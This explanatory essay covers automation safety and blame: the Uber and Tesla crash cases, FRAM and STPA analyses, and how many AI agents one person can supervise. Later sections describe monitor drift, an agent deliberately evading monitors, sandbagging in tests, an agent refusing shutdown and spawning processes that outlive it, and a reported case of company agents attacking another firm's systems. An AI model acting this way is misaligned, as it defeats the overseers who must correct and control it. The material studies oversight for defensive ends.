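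The outcome fits Elish's account because one person, Vasquez, was criminally convicted for a crash that also depended on the company's decisions about software, braking and staffing. Her conduct fits less well. A moral crumple zone requires that the operator had limited control, and Vasquez had a clear view and enough time to respond. She had put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive, and watching a whole television programme seems too deliberate to count as a lapse of vigilance.

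The operator's experience with the car may partly explain her inattention. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and NTSB board member Bruce Landsberg blamed those successful trips for her complacency. Uber had designed its software to depend on her in an emergency, but had removed most of the safeguards that would have kept her attentive or compensated for her inattention. She deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case left out the others who shared it.

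### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A civil jury in Miami divided responsibility differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

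On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable in a wrongful death case tied directly to how Autopilot operated.

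Like Vasquez, McGee was looking for or at a phone instead of the road, and the jury held him mostly responsible. The jury could also consider what Tesla had told its customers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the ruling sending the case to trial mentioned a 2016 Tesla video. Tesla had staged the video, which included the statement that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". That statement makes it harder for Tesla to argue that the driver was the main safeguard.

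Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, a coalition of business groups asked the appeals court to overturn it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, summarises their argument that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March, according to Electrek, but its sponsor can file it again.

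The verdict shows that a court can hold a negligent driver and a manufacturer responsible for the same crash, but one verdict under appeal doesn't show that this is usual. The difference from Tempe may also have more to do with procedure than with legal principle, because Uber settled and no jury had to divide responsibility between the company and its operator.

### Experiments on blame

Each jury sees only one case, so researchers use short written scenarios to study how people divide blame. In studies published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

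Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked whether people make allowances for how hard it is to take over from automation. Their participants recognised that the driver of a partly automated car was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This result supports Elish more directly than her own cases do, because the participants knew that the driver had limited control.

The result isn't universal. Louis Longin and colleagues found in 2023 that people assigned some responsibility to an AI assistant that advised a driver, but hardly any to a simpler aid that gave the same kind of help. People may be more willing to blame a machine that seems intelligent, though blaming the assistant is not the same as blaming the company that made it.

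When an AI gives advice, blame also depends on whether the person agreed with it. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| What the AI had done | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
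| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist had little protection from blame when the AI made the same mistake, since the first two rows do not differ reliably. Jurors were considerably harsher when the AI found the problem. When the researchers also told jurors how often the AI's warnings were false, the brain bleed figure fell from 73% to 49%, but the drop for lung cancer was small and inconclusive.

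A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when she disagreed with them. That might help patients if most of the warnings are right, but it would make her a less independent check on the AI. The participants read a summary online and did not deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages may not carry over to real trials, though the comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single figure.

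### What "operator error" leaves out

Who gets the blame affects hazard analysis because investigators and companies tend to fix what they identify as the cause. An inquiry into the Tempe crash that stopped at "the operator was watching television" would have recommended dismissing her and reminding the others about the phone rule. Uber had done this with 18 people before the crash.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept a person's earlier positions when it reclassified that person and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The crash would have been much less likely to be fatal, even if the operator had never looked up. An analyst using STPA would find such changes by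 asking why the car, as well as the operator, failed to brake.

A company also has a financial reason to keep a nominal supervisor, who can reduce its liability without making the plant safer. Suppose a plant expects an accident costing $10 million once in ten years, or $1 million a year on average. An automatic interlock that would prevent it costs $600,000 a year, so the plant should install one. But if courts assign two-thirds of the loss to the supervisor or her insurer, the plant's expected cost falls to about $330,000 a year, which is less than the interlock would cost.

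The example is simplified. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, so a company can more easily shift the cost to a supervisor who is a customer, such as a car's driver. Accidents also damage a company's reputation, and punitive damages can cancel the saving, as the Florida award would if it survives the appeal. Still, wherever the supervisor carries much of the cost, hazard analysts should not assume that the company will choose the safer design out of self-interest.

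### Does accountability improve checking?

People who defend individual accountability can cite Skitka and Mosier's finding that holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors with an automated aid. People who supervise machines would probably check less if they expected no consequences.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone who cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and whose own opinion they don't know. Making an operator explain a sample of last week's decisions meets most of these conditions, while punishing her years after a crash meets few.

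Uber could fire an operator for using a phone, but she was unlikely to be caught. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB judged that this began to address the problem but did not measure its effect. Uber also put a second person back in the car and changed the software at the same time, so no one could determine the camera's effect from Uber's later record.

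Accountability of this kind fits Elish's argument if it covers only what the person can control. Vasquez could control whether she watched a television show. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked a gauge they needed, so holding them accountable would not have helped them. At the chemical plant, the operator would be accountable for checking the cooling flow, and her managers would be accountable for making sure she can see it, has time to check it and is free to act on it.

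After an accident, the aim of learning what happened still conflicts with the aim of assigning blame. Investigators need the operator to say frankly what she saw and believed, but she has good reason not to if a prosecutor may use her statement. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, told NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse. US law gives companies and witnesses some protection by keeping NTSB's reports out of civil damages cases, but it does not prevent criminal prosecution. A company can reduce the conflict by acting on what it sees in routine checks, when nobody has been hurt and an operator risks little by admitting a mistake.

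## What do resilience engineering and the functional resonance analysis method add?

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who helped found a school of safety research called resilience engineering in the 2000s, argue that analysts should study ordinary work as well as failures. They think that people mostly keep systems safe by adapting to conditions no plan foresaw, and that accident investigations distort the picture of what operators contribute because they cover only the days when something went wrong.

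Hollnagel points out that if a task goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, an analyst who studies only failures learns from one case and ignores the other 9,999. He also argues that success and failure have the same source. For example, a nurse who combines two steps to save time usually helps her patients, but occasionally the same habit contributes to an accident and investigators record it as an error.

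Hollnagel and Woods's claim about human adaptability is hard to test, because an adjustment that prevents an accident seldom leaves a record. Some of the 9,999 successes also owe little to adaptability, since machines such as CERN's automatic interlocks handle many problems on their own. But studying ordinary work is still good advice, even if people deserve less credit than Hollnagel and Woods give them.

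### Work as imagined and work as done

Resilience engineers use "work as imagined" for the work that procedures, training and design documents describe, and "work as done" for what people actually do. According to *How to Ensure Referral and Uptake for COPD Rehabilitation*, a study of patients with lung disease, the two always differ because nobody can describe a complex system in full detail, so staff have to adjust to the situation.

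Actual work can differ greatly from the protocol. *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis* describes interviews with 63 nurses, physicians and pharmacy technicians about how they check patients' medicines at hospital discharge. Their accounts included more activities and people than the protocols, and the steps followed a less orderly sequence. When time or staff ran short, they used their experience to choose between working thoroughly and working efficiently.

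An AI designer who works from the protocol would build a tool for a procedure that nobody follows exactly. To avoid this, *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* modelled 28 observed wound treatments before specifying what a robotic assistant should be able to do.

Woods focuses on what happens when demand exceeds what the designers planned for. He calls a system's capacity to stretch at its limits "graceful extensibility". A crowded ward stretches when nurses postpone paperwork, borrow a colleague from the next ward or call a doctor early. A ward with no slack copes until it suddenly can't, which Woods calls brittleness. He also warns that organisations tend to use every improvement to take on more work. If a hospital introduces AI that monitors patients for deterioration and then gives each nurse more patients, the ward may do better on normal days but worse when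 the AI misses a case.

### How FRAM works

Analysts use Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to study work as done. *Exploring interdependencies, vulnerabilities, gaps and bridges in care transitions of patients* sets out four steps that follow choosing the purpose of the analysis: identifying the functions that everyday work needs, describing how each one varies, tracing how the variations could combine, and proposing ways to manage the result.

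A function is an activity that produces an outcome. On a ward where an AI warns of deteriorating patients, for example, the nurse's assessment of a patient is a function. Analysts describe each function by up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | The nurse's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | An alert arrives on her phone |
| Output | What the function produces | A decision to call the doctor or to keep watching |
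| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | She can safely leave her other patients |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Her time and the patient's chart |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The ward's rules on when to call a doctor |
| Time | Its time limits | Within 30 minutes of the alert |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other, such as its input. For example, the alert is the output of the software's sending function and the input to the nurse's assessment.

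Analysts then describe how each function's output varies in practice. In the simplest version of the method, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Analysts treat some functions as stable and use them as the boundary of the model. Hollnagel calls these background functions and the rest foreground functions.

### An alert on a hospital ward

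The ward in this invented example needs eight functions.

| Function | Who performs it | How it varies on a normal day | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take readings | Nursing assistant | Up to an hour late, which the ward allows | The risk score and the patient's chart |
| Calculate the risk score | AI | Runs only when new readings arrive | The alert |
| Send an alert | Software | Sends nothing during a silence | The nurse, and the start of a silence |
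| Silence repeat alerts | Software | Starts whenever an alert goes out | Control of the next alert |
| Assess the patient | Nurse | Quick or thorough, depending on workload | The doctor |
| Treat the patient | Doctor | Sooner or later, depending on the nurse's call | The patient |
| Staff the ward | Managers | Background | The assistant's and nurse's time |
| Set the alert rules | Managers | Background | The alert threshold and length of the silence |

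The assistant's rounds are due at 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00. After each alert, the software holds back further alerts about the same patient for four hours. This stops extra readings between rounds from triggering repeat alerts, and the pause should end in time for the next round.

One morning, the assistant reaches a patient at 10:40. His score is just over the threshold, and the software sends an alert. The nurse finds him comfortable and decides to wait for the next round, as the ward's rules allow.

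The assistant takes the next readings at 14:05, almost on time. They are clearly worse, but the silence lasts until 14:40, so no alert goes out. On a quiet afternoon the nurse would look through the charts and notice the change, but today she is admitting two new patients, sees no alert on her phone and carries on. No alert goes out when the silence ends either, because the AI calculates a new score only when new readings arrive. The alert goes out at 18:00, almost four hours late.

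Nobody broke a rule, and the software worked as intended. The delay required all three conditions. If the morning round had been on time, the silence would have ended at 14:00 and the software would have sent an alert at 14:05. The same would have happened without the silence. If the nurse had been less busy, she would probably have seen the change herself. Hollnagel uses the term functional resonance for ordinary variations that combine to produce an unexpected outcome.

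In the last step, analysts look for ways to dampen this effect without trying to remove all variation. The assistant was probably late because another patient needed her, so rather than insist on punctual rounds, the hospital could have the software check the latest score whenever a silence ends. That would have produced an alert at 14:40. A three-hour silence would have let the 14:05 readings through, and would do the same after any morning round up to an hour late.

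The analysis also shows that the nurse's habit of reading the charts is a safeguard, though no procedure mentions it. Managers who cut staff because the AI now monitors the patients would weaken that safeguard without knowing it existed.

### Estimating how often variations combine

Analysts can sometimes estimate how likely such a combination is. Suppose each round is equally likely to start at any moment up to 60 minutes late, regardless of the other. The silence blocks the afternoon alert whenever the afternoon round is less late than the morning round, which happens half the time. If the nurse is too busy to read the charts on 30% of afternoons, about 15% of patients who set off an alert in the morning and are worse by the afternoon would get no response until evening.

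That figure is correct only if the three variations are independent, but staffing affects all of them. A busy afternoon distracts the nurse but may also delay the assistant, which gives the silence more time to run out, so 15% could be too high. Simulating the ward's day thousands of times with different delays can account for such links.

Riccardo Patriarca and colleagues published a simulation method for FRAM in 2017 and tried it on air traffic management. They scored variations in timing and precision, drew scores at random many times, and looked for couplings whose combined score often exceeded a limit. Because the scores are ratings rather than minutes or probabilities, the method can rank couplings but can't show how often harm will occur. *Beyond Resource Expansion*, a FRAM study of how hospitals cope with patient surges, acknowledges that the six aspects are hard to quantify.

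### Human and automated overtaking

Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, compared a human driver with a self-driving car (SAE Level 4) overtaking on a rural road. They started with a published task analysis of driving, which served as "work as imagined". Ten people then drove a simulator, taking the place of each of the four drivers in turn, and explained what they were doing. The researchers added the functions and couplings this revealed. They measured how performance varied in a second group of 30 drivers and asked experts about the automation.

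The finished model had 285 functions and 799 couplings. To find the critical functions, the researchers combined each function's variability with a score for how strongly it was connected to the rest. They chose the weights in that score by judgement, such as 2.5 for a link to another driver's function and 2 for a link within the same driver's functions.

The researchers identified 23 critical functions for the human driver and 22 for the automation. The driver's critical functions were mostly actions, such as steering and changing speed, and none involved perception. About two-thirds of the automation's were perception and decision tasks. Some critical functions belonged to other drivers, and a task description covering only the overtaking driver would have missed them. The researchers concluded that designers should aim for collaboration between driver and automation rather than full automation.

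The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The conclusion depends on the chosen weights, and the ratings for the automation come from experts rather than from observing an automated car. The experts gave their views before the end of 2021, and automated cars have changed since.

Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, tested some of the model's predictions with 40 new drivers in a simulator. In some runs the car ahead braked abruptly and weaved, and in others oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h instead of 100. The researchers checked which of the overtaking driver's functions changed. The table shows the results for the basic scenario, without time pressure.

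| What the researchers changed | Predicted to change, and did | Predicted to stay the same, and did | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 22 of 23 | 0 of 5 | 79% |
| Oncoming cars | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 53% |

A much simpler forecast would have beaten the model's 79%. Predicting that every function would change would have been right in 27 of 28 cases (96%) for the car ahead and in 9 of 15 (60%) for the oncoming cars, and the detailed model did worse both times. A car that weaves and brakes probably affects nearly everything the driver behind it does, so this was a poor test of individual couplings. The researchers also manipulated only two of the 210 foreground functions. Even so, the result gives no reason to trust the model's finer distinctions. When a truck replaced the car ahead, accuracy for the oncoming cars fell to 27%.

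Grabbe and colleagues conclude that such tests can calibrate a FRAM model but not validate it, so analysts should use the results to correct the couplings. In conference slides, Grabbe (2023) adds that a FRAM model is only partly falsifiable because its functions interact and it produces no single measurable output. This limitation is acceptable when the model helps designers think, but much harder to accept when it supports a recommendation about who should drive.

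### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used FRAM to examine a coding agent that works inside the company developing it. They modelled six functions. A developer sets tasks, the agent writes code, automated tests and a human reviewer decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system looks for dangerous behaviour. Computing infrastructure and company policy are the background functions. The analysis identified four ways safeguards could weaken through ordinary use.

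| Pattern | How it could develop |
|---|---|
| Controls drift together | Staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and keep the same review rules as the volume of code grows |
| New model, old monitoring | The company upgrades the agent while its monitoring remains tuned to the previous one |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | The agent's code and tests accumulate, so any bias it has enters the tests meant to catch it |
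| The explanation steers the review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code and confirms it instead of judging the code independently |

The first pattern is the most valuable. A list of the company's safeguards would include a restricted environment, a monitoring system and a human reviewer, which look like separate layers. In the FRAM diagram, one policy function controls all three, so the same pressure to work faster can weaken them all at once. Process engineers would not count them as independent. The diagram also shows that the monitoring system examines a session only after it ends, so its warning may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code.

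Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies manage the drift by tracking figures such as the amount of agent-written code per reviewer and the number and age of exceptions. Claude Code's auto mode already partly addresses the fourth pattern, because its classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations.

All four patterns are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and interviewed nobody, so they modelled work as imagined, although the method is meant for work as done. A language model also suggested some of the candidate patterns. The researchers discarded two of their own ideas, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

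Applying FRAM to AI agents also required changing the usual assumption that technology is much less variable than people. That assumption suits a pump, but an AI agent may solve the same task differently each time.

### FRAM and STPA on the same system

Carlucci and colleagues analysed the same agent with STPA, which starts from dangerous control actions. They found, among other things, that the safety team might order the agent to stop too late because of a slow approval procedure or a delayed warning. FRAM instead suggested how the arrangements around that order could deteriorate over months. The researchers recommend using STPA first and FRAM afterwards, but one team did both analyses, so the study cannot show what each method would have found alone.

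In *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* (2025), Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues had one researcher apply FRAM and another apply STPA to a published model of how a community shares a natural resource and maintains the infrastructure it needs. They compared results only afterwards. Both analyses found similar central problems, such as overuse of the resource and too little maintenance. The FRAM analyst had to put the activities in order and decide what happens when one is late. The STPA analyst's control diagram showed who controlled whom, but not where delays could occur.

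Leveson and Thomas make missing and delayed actions standard questions in STPA's third step, so Demmer and colleagues are wrong to say that its search for unsafe control actions doesn't explicitly consider them. Demmer and colleagues also used only one analyst per method, so their comparison can't separate differences between the methods from differences between the people. They recommend using STPA to prevent foreseeable hazards, then FRAM to cope with whatever hazards remain.

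They also summarise earlier comparisons. In one that used coal mine incidents, researchers judged STPA more comprehensive but FRAM's diagrams easier to understand. A comparison using a refinery accident found that STPA concentrates on levels of control, while FRAM gives a broader view of knock-on effects.

On the ward, STPA would probably find the muted alert faster than FRAM. "The software does not send an alert when the patient is deteriorating" is an obvious unsafe control action, and an analyst working backwards from it would soon find the muting. She could more easily overlook the late morning round, since the ward allows it and it does no harm by itself. Analysts using FRAM examine such individually harmless variations from the start, but they must also examine many that never matter.

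### Objections

Grabbe and colleagues accept that two analysts would probably build different FRAM models of the same work, and that one analyst might do so on two occasions. They therefore think the usual repeatability test is unsuitable, and advise analysts to combine documents, interviews, observation and workshops. Carlucci and colleagues reply that all such methods require judgement, and that FRAM at least makes the judgements visible to others. This is a good defence of using FRAM as a source of ideas for engineers to check, but it doesn't justify choosing between two designs by their FRAM scores, since another analyst might reverse the ranking.

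FRAM also takes a lot of work. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study at a veterinary hospital, found the method demanding and suggested that distinguishing preconditions from resources might not help much. The overtaking model was too large for its creators to describe in full. Seven experts needed several long meetings to check it, after a planned workshop proved inefficient. Grabbe and colleagues made it easier to read by arranging the functions by driver and stage of the manoeuvre, and ranking them.

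Analysts have no rule for when to stop adding functions, which is partly why one model has six and another 285. Hollnagel's answer is that they can stop at background functions, which are activities stable enough to take for granted. But whether an activity is stable depends on the period they consider. Carlucci and colleagues treated company policy as a background function because it hardly changes during one coding task, yet in their most important pattern, policy drifts over months.

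The word "resonance" also has critics. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* traces it to physics, where small pushes at the right frequency build up a large movement, as when pushing a child on a swing. Most work has no natural frequency, and "several ordinary delays coincided" would often be just as informative. Hollnagel argues that the variations are not random, because people in similar conditions take similar shortcuts, so their combined effects form patterns that analysts can look for. That is a good reason to study combinations, but it doesn't justify the term "resonance". The ward example is closer to the literal meaning than most, since the silence and the gap between rounds both last four hours, but an analyst would notice this from the timetable alone.

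For AI agents, FRAM's most serious limit is its assumption that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would break this assumption. Their four patterns can occur without such intent, so they would also apply to a well-behaved agent. But a company that suspects its agent of hiding its actions cannot treat the agent's behaviour as ordinary variation, and needs tests designed to catch deception.

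## Can one person supervise many AI agents?

The coding agent in the FRAM study had one developer and one reviewer. Much of the economic appeal of agents comes from having one person run many of them, and the number she can supervise depends on how much of her time each one takes.

An AI agent chooses each step towards its goal based on the result of the last one, so a coding agent may change files, run tests and try again for an hour without consulting anyone. One developer can start ten such agents in a morning.

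The plant operator watches one process through instruments, and it heats up at a speed she can follow. The supervisor of ten agents has ten tasks at different stages, and each agent can run several commands in the time she needs to read one. Much of what she knows about the work also comes from the agents' own summaries, so an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably describe its work wrongly too.

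### The fan-out calculation

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can control at once "fan-out". Their basic formula for it uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to bring its performance back up.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

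The 1 stands for the robot she is dealing with at the moment.

Suppose each agent sends its supervisor two requests an hour and each request takes her 90 seconds. In every half hour, the agent then runs alone for 28.5 minutes and takes 1.5 minutes of her time, which gives a fan-out of 28.5 / 1.5 + 1 = 20. With 30 agents, she would get 60 requests an hour, which would take her 90 minutes to handle.

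If the agents stop and wait for the supervisor, each request waits about 15 minutes on average, and the 30 agents get no more done than 20 would. Olsen and Wood call this levelling-off the fan-out plateau in *Fan-out*. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that they found it at about eight simulated robots in a search task, but some tasks in its own experiments had no plateau. The supervisor can instead keep up by spending 60 seconds on each request, or by approving requests unread, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done with the planted commands.

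Even 20 agents are too many, because they would occupy her for the whole hour. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of an hour is 42 minutes, enough for 28 requests from 14 agents.

### What the calculation leaves out

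Olsen and Wood think interaction time has at least four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the person gets more robots, so interaction time isn't a fixed property of the agent. With a coding agent, giving the command may be a single click, and recalling what the agent was doing can easily take longer than the decision. If recalling takes two minutes, the interaction time in the example rises to 3.5 minutes and the fan-out falls from 20 to 9.

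Neglect time also depends on the person supervising. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without a user, by placing a simulated robot at random and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were much too high. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones. A supplier's claim that an agent can work alone for eight hours has the same weakness, because it describes the agent's ability and not how long a responsible supervisor would leave it alone.

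Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it has a problem.

| What the supervisor's time includes | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 1.5 minutes | None | 20 |
| Also recalling what the agent was doing | 3.5 minutes | None | 9.1 |
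| Also four minutes before she attends to the agent | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.8 |

The last row is debatable because it counts waiting as a use of the supervisor's time, although she can help one agent while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell had drones in mind, which keep flying while they wait and may fly into danger. A software agent that stops and asks loses only time, so 4.8 is probably too pessimistic for it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that carries on with a mistake, because the damage can grow until she notices.

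The formula also assumes that the robots work independently. Coding agents that change the same program don't, because they build on each other's mistakes. The supervisor may have to stop all of them to fix one agent's mistake.

### Drones and search robots

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them officers or cadets and none with experience of operating real drones. In two half-hour sessions, each person supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Unexpected events forced them to change the plan seven times in one session and 13 times in the other. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation.

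Delays from queues averaged 35 seconds, while delays from problems that the person hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the person was doing nothing else at the time, so these delays did not come from having too much to do, and a workload sum would not include them.

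At the highest level of automation, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including the waiting times still cut the predicted fan-out by 36% at this level, and by up to 67% at other levels. People struggled most at the second-highest level, where software predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They kept adjusting the schedule and lost track of the drones. An AI assistant that helps a supervisor manage her agents could distract her in the same way.

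Each level had only three people, so the comparisons between levels are weak. The amount of unnoticed waiting did not differ significantly across the four levels overall. The finding that unnoticed problems caused the most waiting is better supported, because it held in both sessions.

Better automation raises fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, though sometimes only a little. In a simulated search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the calculated fan-out was 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan how to carry out the task and 2.30 for one that could. The planning robot saved its operator a good deal of attention, but by this estimate one operator could still manage only two of them.

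### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already run at much higher ratios. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes how their remote staff help the cars through complicated situations. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person.

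The ratio is possible because the job is narrow. The staff give advice, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a separate US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. Each car is supposed to recognise when it needs help, so nobody has to watch 43 cars at once.

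By Waymo's figures, 70 people are on duty around the clock, or 11,760 staff hours a week, and the cars give about 400,000 rides a week, so each staff hour covers roughly 34 rides. If a request takes 90 seconds and staff should be busy no more than 70% of the time, each person can answer 28 requests an hour, or about four for every five rides. Demand peaks at certain hours, so the safe average is lower. Whether the staff are overloaded depends on how many requests the cars send. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often people intervene, and his office (2026) published a report on the replies.

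The inquiry found that the connection delay between car and remote worker varied from company to company, which suggests that each decided for itself how much delay was safe. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker, but Senator Markey's office notes that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The car is also meant to catch the person's mistakes, which partly reverses the usual arrangement. A remote worker who handles dozens of unfamiliar scenes an hour will sometimes misread one, and the car needs an independent way to detect the mistake.

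### Coding and research agents

Evidence on people who run software agents is newer and more limited. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. These figures don't show how many agents each person was running, or whether the interruptions came in time.

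Carlucci and colleagues analysed public documents from AI companies that describe supervision of agents on a larger scale. In some companies, an automated monitor reads almost all of the internal coding agents' activity. A second automated stage discards most of the monitor's warnings and summarises the rest, and people examine tens of sessions a week. Where the documents specify a delay, a person sees a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. Some agents work for hours or a whole day, so they may take many steps between human checks.

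At this scale, people supervise a filter and see an agent only if the filter picks it out. The fan-out formula is based on a different kind of supervision. The descriptions come from the companies themselves and don't show how many serious problems the filter misses.

A useful experiment would give developers two, five or ten agents on the same kinds of task, plant errors in the agents' work, and measure how many errors the developers catch and how long it takes to catch them. The drone results suggest that researchers should measure the time to notice a problem separately from the time to answer a request.

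### The human controller in STPA studies

Two recent studies apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines a generic loop in which a person controls a process that contains an AI. Carlucci and colleagues examine the coding agent described earlier. Both studies are analytical, and neither observed supervisors. Barrett and colleagues also left out interactions between several agents, so their results apply to a supervisor of many agents only by extension.

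In many of the dangerous cases, a supervisor takes the correct action too late. Carlucci and colleagues list a developer who shuts an agent down only after it has refused several commands, one who corrects it after it has finished the task wrongly, and one who removes its excess permissions after it has used them. Even a prompt command can fail if the agent has started other processes that continue without it, or if an automated pipeline has already picked up the faulty code. Barrett and colleagues add that when an AI acts much faster than a person can react, the person has to act on a prediction of what it will do, which may be poor if the system is complex. A stop button doesn't solve this problem, because the person would have to press it before seeing anything wrong.

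Missing feedback explains some of the delays. A warning may sit in a queue, appear on a screen that the supervisor doesn't normally open, or describe a state that has since changed. Routine messages from other agents may also bury it. Carlucci and colleagues treat automated components having sole control over which critical information reaches the supervisor as a hazard in itself, and they would require that the supervisor always have access to the unfiltered record.

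The supervisor's process model can also be out of date. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, she underrates the AI, either because it has gained unexpected abilities or because it deliberately did badly in tests, so the safeguards suit a weaker system than the one in use. In another, operating conditions drift from those in training, and she doesn't know that the AI now behaves differently. These mistakes matter more when one person supervises many agents, because an overnight model update can make her beliefs about all 30 wrong at once.

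Barrett and colleagues also describe a supervisor who knows that she should act but doesn't. Her organisation may depend on the AI so much that switching it off is expensive, or it may have relaxed its rules after a period without incidents that was only luck. Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in the published safety frameworks, which name someone who can allow a model into internal use before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict one. The researchers point out that the companies may well have such a person and not have said so. A supervisor who sees a problem still needs to know whom to contact, at any hour.

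As usual with STPA, neither study estimates how likely any of this is. A language model drafted about 250 of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios and the researchers then checked them, so the list may be skewed towards failures people have already written about.

### Nine days in July

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a real example of delayed feedback. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage.

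The people responsible for the agents therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, and a week from its end, to recognise what had happened. The attack had been public for four of those days. The 30-minute delay the companies describe applies only to sessions that a monitor flags. A company's real delay also depends on cases that no monitor flags or that nobody connects with its own agents.

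This is one event, and the dates alone don't explain the delay. The staff may have had too many agents to follow, received no warning, or received one and misread it. Each cause would need a different remedy.

### What a company can do

The simplest remedy is to run fewer agents per person. A company can find its own limit by timing real requests, including the minutes spent recalling what the agent was doing, and adding agents only until the supervisor is busy 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found some support for leaving slack, using an experiment and a simulation of several operators sharing a group of robots. The simulation suggested that operators may do better below their maximum capacity. But the drone operators had only four vehicles and still overlooked problems while they were idle. Running fewer agents gives the supervisor time to act on the problems she notices, but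 it doesn't ensure that she notices them.

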